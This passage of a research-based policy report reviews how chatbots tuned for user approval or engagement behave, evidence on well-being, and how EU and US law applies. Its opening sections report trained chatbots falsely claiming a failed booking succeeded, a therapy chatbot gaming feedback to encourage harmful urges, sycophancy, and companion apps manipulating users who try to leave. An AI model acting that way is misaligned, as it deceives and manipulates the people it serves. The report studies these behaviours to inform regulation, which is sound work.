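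In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harmful urges, even when safety examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

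Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed these changes. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained therapy chatbot scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so training on real users might have gone differently. But the 2 percent result weakens this objection, because it requires only a small share of users to reward bad advice. On a service with 100 million users, 2 percent would be 2 million people.

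### Meta's test on real users

Researchers at Meta later tried something similar on the public, training a model for the Meta AI chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

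Researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts from users, and tested each on at least a million user prompts. The version with the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than the version with none, though hearts remained rare, at a little over one per thousand replies. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16 percent, and its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

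Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily tuned version, which sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations.

Meta had picked a signal associated with retention, but the resulting chatbot tried to end conversations. Han and colleagues don't report whether the heart-trained versions changed retention itself. They mention that a company could use other signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. Training the chatbot to keep users in the conversation would probably have made it ask more follow-up questions.

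### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which led GPT-4o to flatter users, shows how a change like this can get through a company's checks. The update included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI, the model with all the changes combined flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

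OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its other tests of the model's behaviour generally produced good results. The A/B test could not reveal the problem, since people tend to like flattery. The only remaining check was the expert testers, and OpenAI overrode their doubts.

OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a more specific warning, about excessive validation.

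The company first changed the model's standing instructions, on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- try some models on volunteers first.

OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Longer-term measures might not have helped, because the flattering candidate model had also done well on daily return visits. A company that judged it by retention would have had another reason to release it.

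### Sycophancy without engagement tuning

A chatbot can be sycophantic even if its developer never rewarded approval or continued use. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

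This fits Shapira and colleagues' results better than it first appears to, because if reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts, preference training can easily leave average agreement unchanged or lower it. Yang and colleagues also studied published training recipes rather than training on users' ratings of replies to their own messages, so they did not test what OpenAI did in April 2025.

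A developer's model can also inherit sycophancy from another company's model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how sycophancy can pass from a "teacher" model to a new one through ordinary preference data. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a chatbot's flattery alone that the company tuned it for engagement, and would need to see how the company trained it.

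### What companion apps say when users leave

The best evidence on manipulative replies in commercial products comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. They audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a character and then send a stock goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

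PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, so a companion app can operate without them.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. It answered each person with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

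| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
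| Saying it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The remaining category in the audit, ignoring the goodbye altogether, made up 3 percent of manipulative replies.

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. The paper reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that figure is so large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell left almost at once. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. Among those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many seemed to answer out of politeness. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

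Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick complaint and left. Of those who kept writing after the character grabbed their arm and refused to let them go, 33 percent reacted negatively, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?" Only 4 percent reacted negatively to the hint.

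The hint also did not make people significantly more likely to say they would leave the app, whereas pleading and refusing to let go made them much more likely to say so. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest replies, but it gives them little reason to drop the hint, which was the most effective. This conclusion is tentative because people reacted to a single exchange in an imaginary app, and nobody tracked whether real users left.

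The study does not show why the apps' characters behave this way. Tuning for engagement could explain it, but two findings count against that. Of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai gave them least often, even though its researchers had published their methods for increasing engagement. And the most effective tactic was only the fourth most common, although an app that tuned its farewells to prolong chats should use it most. The characters may instead be imitating the clingy lovers and dramatic partings in the fiction they learned from.

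Goodbyes are also a small part of the subject, since only 12 to 23 percent of conversations contained one in the three sets of chatbot conversations that the researchers examined. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better. The conversation could have ended naturally there, but the companion asked him to say more about the feeling.

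### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of prompts for comparing models. One benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025), tests for "user retention" with messages that ask for friendship, such as one from a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to. Another, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), uses 368 prompts and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). But a warm answer to a lonely person may just be a good answer, so these tests do not show that the replies are meant to prolong use.

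*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for more specific tactics, including cliffhangers, topics left open for next time and guilt about the user's absence. It also counts "feel free to reach out anytime", which many people would consider polite. Meta's heart-trained model used very similar phrases while trying to end conversations, so this item could penalize a model for ending a conversation when the test is meant to catch attempts to keep users engaged.

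Another benchmark, HumaneBench, measures how easily a company could make a model act against its users' well-being. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that researchers gave 800 prompts to 15 models. Most became harmful when told to disregard the user's well-being, but GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. This matters for companion apps because a developer can build one on another company's model and supply its own instructions. However, the HumaneBench and INTIMA results are poor evidence about today's chatbots, because they cover models available in 2025 that newer ones have since replaced.

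Newer benchmarks use longer or more realistic conversations. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user starts by asking for advice on minor matters and gradually becomes unable to decide anything without the chatbot. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from performed warmth. Models built for role-play rank near the bottom. Longer conversations should reveal habits that a single prompt misses. They could still miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only with a few susceptible users, unless some of the simulated users were similarly susceptible.

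### What companies say about engagement

The companies' statements are hard to compare because they refer to different measures. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues openly aimed for longer conversations and higher retention. Han and colleagues' paper is research, not a statement of Meta's policy. They chose heart reactions partly because they are linked to retention, and suggested training on retention itself in future. But they warned that retention is much harder to predict from a single reply.

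OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent, but that statement does not cover retention. In the Chai experiment, the reward model that barely lengthened conversations still raised retention by about a quarter.

To check such a statement, an outsider would need to know which signals a company rewards in training, how heavily it weights each one, and which results it uses to decide whether to release a model. Han and colleagues published the weights for their experiment. OpenAI has named some of the signals behind the April update but has not disclosed their weights.

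## What does chatbot use do to people's well-being and relationships?

Talking to a chatbot often makes people feel better for a while, and in some short experiments it has reduced loneliness. Results over several weeks look worse. In the largest trial, adults asked to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual. In another, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But these trials compared more chatbot use with less. Almost nobody has compared a chatbot tuned to keep people using it with an otherwise identical one, which is the comparison most relevant to a law on engagement optimization.

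### Adding chatbots and taking them away

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group continued as usual. Half of the 12,365 participants were in the chatbot group, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The chatbot group ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life, with more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

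The same people rated their AI conversations as enjoyable, so a company that looked only at ratings would have missed the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or keep a person dwelling on them, leaving that person less inclined to go out or call someone.

The trial has two main limits. Many participants would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot every day, so the results may not apply to people who do. And with more than 12,000 participants, the trial can detect effects too small for any one person to notice. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes two surveys four weeks apart, so the trial also cannot show whether the effects lasted.

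*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford-led experiment that took AI away from people who already used it. The team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for a single day in the other.

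Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 46th. This effect is close in size to the well-being gain Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to cut back on social media. The two-week group also reported more in-person interactions and more social support, and they did not work noticeably less. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

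Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations they shared. In written comments, some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't need to ask a colleague. If the loneliness arises because ChatGPT is useful enough to replace such conversations, a ban on clingy goodbyes or flattery would not prevent it.

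Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected their social lives to improve. Having the control group abstain for a day reduces this problem but does not remove it. The follow-up results are also hard to explain. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, although the usage data participants shared showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups. People may have kept new habits of asking each other for help. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

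### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes several. In one, people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot instructed to be useless, helpful, or helpful and empathetic. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the useless version had no effect on loneliness, the helpful one reduced it a little, and the empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did. De Freitas is not an uncritical supporter of companion apps, since he later led the study of manipulative goodbyes.

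This matters for regulation because warmth may be one reason people keep using a companion app, and here it also helped them. In another experiment, people talked to the empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also draws on user reviews of companion apps, many of which describe relief from loneliness. Reviews are much weaker evidence, since people who quickly quit an app may never write one.

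A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia found a smaller benefit. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes how 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, messaged a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted another student and by about 2 percent in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media. The chatbot did improve students' mood.

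UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words does not explain the result. Students were more likely to return that empathy when their partner was a person, and the researchers suggest that people may need to give care as well as receive it. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine afterwards. However, the study used a small OpenAI model on the messaging service Discord, and a commercial companion with a character and a shared history might have done better.

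Chatbots may be more useful to people with few alternatives. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. People often join such programmes when they feel especially bad and would have improved somewhat anyway, so the decline is convincing evidence that the chatbot helped only if a similar group without it improved less. Still, an 85-year-old who lives alone has fewer colleagues to consult than the ChatGPT users in the Stanford trial, so a chatbot would displace less human contact.

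Short and long studies can reach different results and both be right. A 15-minute experiment measures how someone feels right after a chat. Because the researchers have set that time aside, the chat can't replace other contact, such as a phone call to a sister, as it can over a month of use. In the Stanford trial, the gap in daily social interactions between the groups widened over the two weeks, which suggests that such changes take time to build up.

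The results also depend on the comparison group. De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic chatbot with worse chatbots, while Fréget and colleagues compared daily AI conversations with ordinary life, which includes other people. A chatbot could therefore be better for someone than 15 minutes with a useless program but still worse than an ordinary evening.

### Does a warmer chatbot make people more attached?

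*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they found a pattern in those numbers that goes with "relationship-seeking" replies, such as those that claim feelings, joke, or show a personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They made five versions, with the pattern's strength ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

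The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population, to one version of the chatbot each. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people how engaging and likeable each conversation was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when their conversations ended.

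In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But people's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with warmer versions. People who had talked to warm versions also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship.

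Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 percent of participants, a pattern the paper treats as a sign of dependency forming. But wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent, so 28 percent would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated. The observed share is lower than that, which makes it less alarming. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people given a warm version of the chatbot than among those given a cold one, or about one additional person in every 23. Combining a warm version with personal topics raised this to one additional person in every 11.

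Most of this evidence is about what people said they felt. At the end of the study, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. But on average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Participants had to chat on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether those who "wanted" the chatbot more would have used it more.

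The trial found no sign that a chatbot's warmth affected people's emotional or social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was also too small to distinguish from zero. Warm versions improved people's mood straight after a chat, but this effect faded over the month.

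The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm, since people who had them did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. But that comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to those two groups.

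Two other results bear on design rules. Memory had little effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it, so restricting memory alone may do little. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of +0.5, while the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about +0.3. A company tuning for engagement would therefore have reason to make its chatbot somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible, and a rule aimed only at extreme displays of affection could miss the level at which engagement and attachment are highest.

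In an earlier four-week trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. The 981 participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. Compared with open-ended chats, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, which makes it harder to treat the two as a single harm.

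The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. Fortune (2025) reported this result and suggested that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". But the researchers did not randomize how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum. Lonely participants may have chatted more to begin with, so this result is no stronger evidence of cause than a survey, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

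### Sycophancy and other people

Flattery from chatbots may damage relationships even when it doesn't make anyone feel lonely. In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm what users had done, even when users described unethical or harmful behaviour, according to The Next Web (2026). In three experiments with more than 2,400 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

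That last result gives companies a commercial reason to allow sycophancy, as OpenAI's test of the HH model also did. Sycophancy can harm someone who never used the chatbot, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. Neither user ratings nor a survey of users' well-being would detect that harm. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so the experiments do not show how many real friendships suffer.

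### Why surveys of users mislead

Lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. Suppose a town of 1,000 has 200 lonely people, and 40 percent of them use a companion app, as do 10 percent of everyone else. Half of the app's 160 users would be lonely, compared with 14 percent of non-users. A survey would show a strong link between the app and loneliness even if the app had no effect on anyone. The link could appear even if the app made users less lonely, as long as it didn't close the gap.

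Comparisons between heavy and light users have the same problem. OpenAI combined an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with a survey of users and found that most people treat ChatGPT as a tool. Platformer reports that the heaviest tenth of users were more concerning, because heavy use was associated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people. Loneliness could be a result of heavy use, a cause of it, or both.

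Usage data are better for estimating how many people might be affected. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same rate among today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be about 1.8 million people. The estimate depends on where OpenAI draws the line between attachment and ordinary friendliness, and it covers only what people reveal in their messages.

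Companion apps attract a different group of users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also shared their chats, which contained more than 400,000 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Stanford University (2026) reports that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, and that the link was strongest among those who mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores.

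People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their companions tended to have lower well-being. The researchers found this striking because opening up to other people usually goes with higher well-being. They suggest that chatbots may be worse confidants because they cannot share anything of their own in return. That is possible, but the pattern could also arise because people in serious trouble have more to disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect in its headline, which a survey at one point in time cannot establish.

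Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. An increase in chatbot use predicted a later increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a later change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. So there is good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and it is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

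*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also followed Character.AI users for about a year. It found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. This fits the French and Stanford trials. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers used a standard statistical correction for dropout, which works only if its assumptions about the people who left are right. If people whose lives had improved were the least interested in answering the second survey, the results would look too bleak. Even if everyone had answered, the link might not be causal, because an event such as a divorce could both increase someone's chatbot use and lower their well-being.

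### What the evidence shows about tuning

To find out how tuning a chatbot for engagement affects people, researchers would need to vary the tuning, let people use the chatbot as much as they liked, and measure both use and well-being. The closest experiments each did only part of this.

| Experiment | What differed between the chatbots | Measured how much people chose to use them | Measured well-being |
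|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues, on Chai | Whether a reward model picked replies to increase engagement | Yes | No |
| The goodbye experiment | The reply when someone tried to leave | Yes, for one conversation | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | How relationship-seeking the model was | No, the schedule was fixed | Yes |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Whether the chatbot was useless, helpful or empathetic | No, each chat lasted 15 minutes | Yes, loneliness |

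Tuning a chatbot could harm people by making each conversation worse, or by getting them to spend more time in conversations that replace human company. Kirk and colleagues' results are evidence against the first, at least for warmth and over four weeks in the general population. They provide no evidence on the second because all participants followed the same schedule. The results are also averages over a broad sample, so they could hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users, of the kind alleged in lawsuits over deaths.

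The French and Stanford trials make the second possibility plausible. In both, more AI use went with less human company and more loneliness, and the Chai experiment showed that tuning can raise 30-day retention by more than 30 percent. Together, these results suggest we should expect tuning that raises retention to make at least some people lonelier. But this inference combines results from a companion app, a month of assigned conversations and two weeks without AI, and one result counts against it. In the Stanford trial, people who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did.

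This evidence makes a stronger case for requiring companies to test for such effects than for banning a particular tone of voice. A company could randomly give some consenting adults a retention-tuned model and others the same model without that tuning, then survey their loneliness after three months. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the size found in the Stanford trial.

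## Which existing laws already reach chatbots?

Many existing laws apply to chatbots, but few clearly cover how a chatbot talks to its users. The EU has placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act because it searches the web, so those rules may not cover ordinary conversations. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation by AI, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. In the United States, state laws on addictive feeds do not fit generated replies. Families there have sued chatbot makers over the deaths of their children, arguing that the chatbots are defective products.

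### Private conversations and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns and its duty to protect minors apply only to online platforms. A platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. Conversations with Replika fall outside this definition because only the user sees them and Replika's model generates the replies.

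In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) apply the definition to ChatGPT. They argue that OpenAI stores prompts at users' request, since people expect to find their old chats. But OpenAI does not publish those chats, so storing them does not make ChatGPT a platform. A user can share a chat through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find it.

Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs, by contrast, meet the definition of a platform. Paying users build these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and can publish them for any registered user to find. The same reasoning would probably cover Character.AI, whose users write and publish characters, but not a Replika companion that talks to one person. Even on Character.AI, users publish a character's description, while the model writes the replies. The ban on dark patterns concerns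 the design of a platform's interface, and a court might not treat a character's plea for the user to stay as part of that interface.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the live web, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46 percent of prompts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. That is more than three times the threshold for the Act's strictest rules.

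On 31 August 2026, the European Commission formally classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

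Because the EU classified ChatGPT as a search engine, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the articles on dark patterns and minors don't apply to it. Calling it a platform would have had a drawback too. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that platforms are shielded from liability for what their users post, so the label could have implied that ChatGPT's own words were someone else's content.

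Observers disagree about whether the designation covers conversations that involve no search. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the designation largely excludes them. A request for a list of election candidates would fall under the Act, but a discussion of whom to vote for might not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, named emotional dependency and addictive design among the risks that the strongest duties may not cover.

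Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic, because very large services must also assess risks from their "related systems", and the chat function could be one. The same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches first, so if training has made it flatter people, it will probably do so in both cases. That is a good reason to assess search and chat together. But emotional dependence seems most likely to develop in long personal chats, where search plays little part, so OpenAI could argue that this risk does not come from its search engine.

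The Commission's treatment of WhatsApp weakly supports a narrow reading. It designated only Channels, which broadcasts to large audiences, and *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) explicitly excludes private messages. But the Act leaves private messaging out of its definition of a platform because such messaging connects a limited number of people, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT involves only one person. The Commission had not published its full decision on ChatGPT when these commentators wrote in early September.

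ChatGPT must also offer a version of any recommender system that does not use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, suggests that letting users turn off memory and open a temporary chat could satisfy this. But even with memory off, someone may reveal a job, an illness and a political opinion within a single chat, and the model will use all of them in its next answer. A version that ignored them would barely be able to hold a conversation. Turning off memory might also do little to reduce dependence, since memory had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

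### Chatbots inside social networks

A chatbot built into a social network is easier to regulate because the network is already a platform. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists illegal content among those risks. The case is therefore a precedent for treating a chatbot as part of a platform, but not for treating emotional dependence as a breach.

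The European Commission's guidelines on minors also call for safeguards around chatbots built into platforms (*Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025). According to JD Supra's *European Commission Publishes DSA Guidelines on the Protection of Minors Online*, platforms should turn AI features off by default, avoid enticing minors to use them, and remind minors that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person. A 14-year-old is therefore better protected when using a chatbot inside Instagram than when using the same model in a separate app, although the separate app may be more absorbing.

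### State laws on addictive feeds

The feed laws in New York and California cover only material that other users have posted or shared, so they do not cover a chatbot's newly written replies, however personalized. Web pages that a chatbot finds and cites do not fit well either, because their publishers did not post them to the chatbot's service and both laws exempt search results.

The laws could still reach parts of a companion app. If Character.AI recommends user-made characters to a teenager based on earlier chats, its recommendation page looks much like an addictive feed. In New York, the service would also have to meet the 20 percent threshold. Even if the laws applied, the company could comply by no longer personalizing the recommendations, and the teenager could keep talking to the same character all night.

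New York's ban on night-time notifications has the same gap. It applies only to services with addictive feeds, so a stand-alone companion app could still message a minor at 2 a.m. to say that a character feels lonely.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not depend on who posted what. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which an authority must establish:

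- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

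Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines define vulnerability broadly enough to include emotional susceptibility. However, the vulnerability must result from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Children clearly qualify. A lonely 40-year-old with a good job and no disability probably does not, although loneliness is a common reason for using a companion app.

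The guidelines are well suited to chatbots in one respect, because "purposefully" does not require a person to have intended the manipulation. They recognise that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gamed human feedback when it learned to encourage harmful urges in susceptible users. The guidelines exempt incidental behaviour if the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. Testing for sycophancy before launch would help a company claim that exemption.

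The guidelines also tell authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion".

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Act does not define the term, but recital 29 refers to important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that may build up over time. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion chatbot's pleading delayed people by well under a minute on average, and Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a warmer chatbot on average emotional health. An authority would have a much stronger case if a chatbot had encouraged a particular child to self-harm. Article 5 therefore seems better suited to rare, severe cases than to a design that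 leaves millions of people with slightly less sleep or company.

The European Commission thinks the AI Act's existing bans are sufficient for now. Its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that Article 5 of the Act already covers the most harmful uses of AI for dark patterns and addictive design. Article 5 may also cover companion chatbots that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The Commission did not propose an amendment but plans to monitor companion chatbots closely. Most member states it consulted also saw no need for change, mainly because no one had experience enforcing the bans yet.

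Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but its enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and many countries were slow to appoint them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026, seven months after all 27 were due. There appears to be no publicly known Article 5 case against a chatbot maker.

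The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The Next Web reports that the experts advising on this singled out weapons, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation, so a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to be a priority in those assessments.

### Italy's fine on Replika

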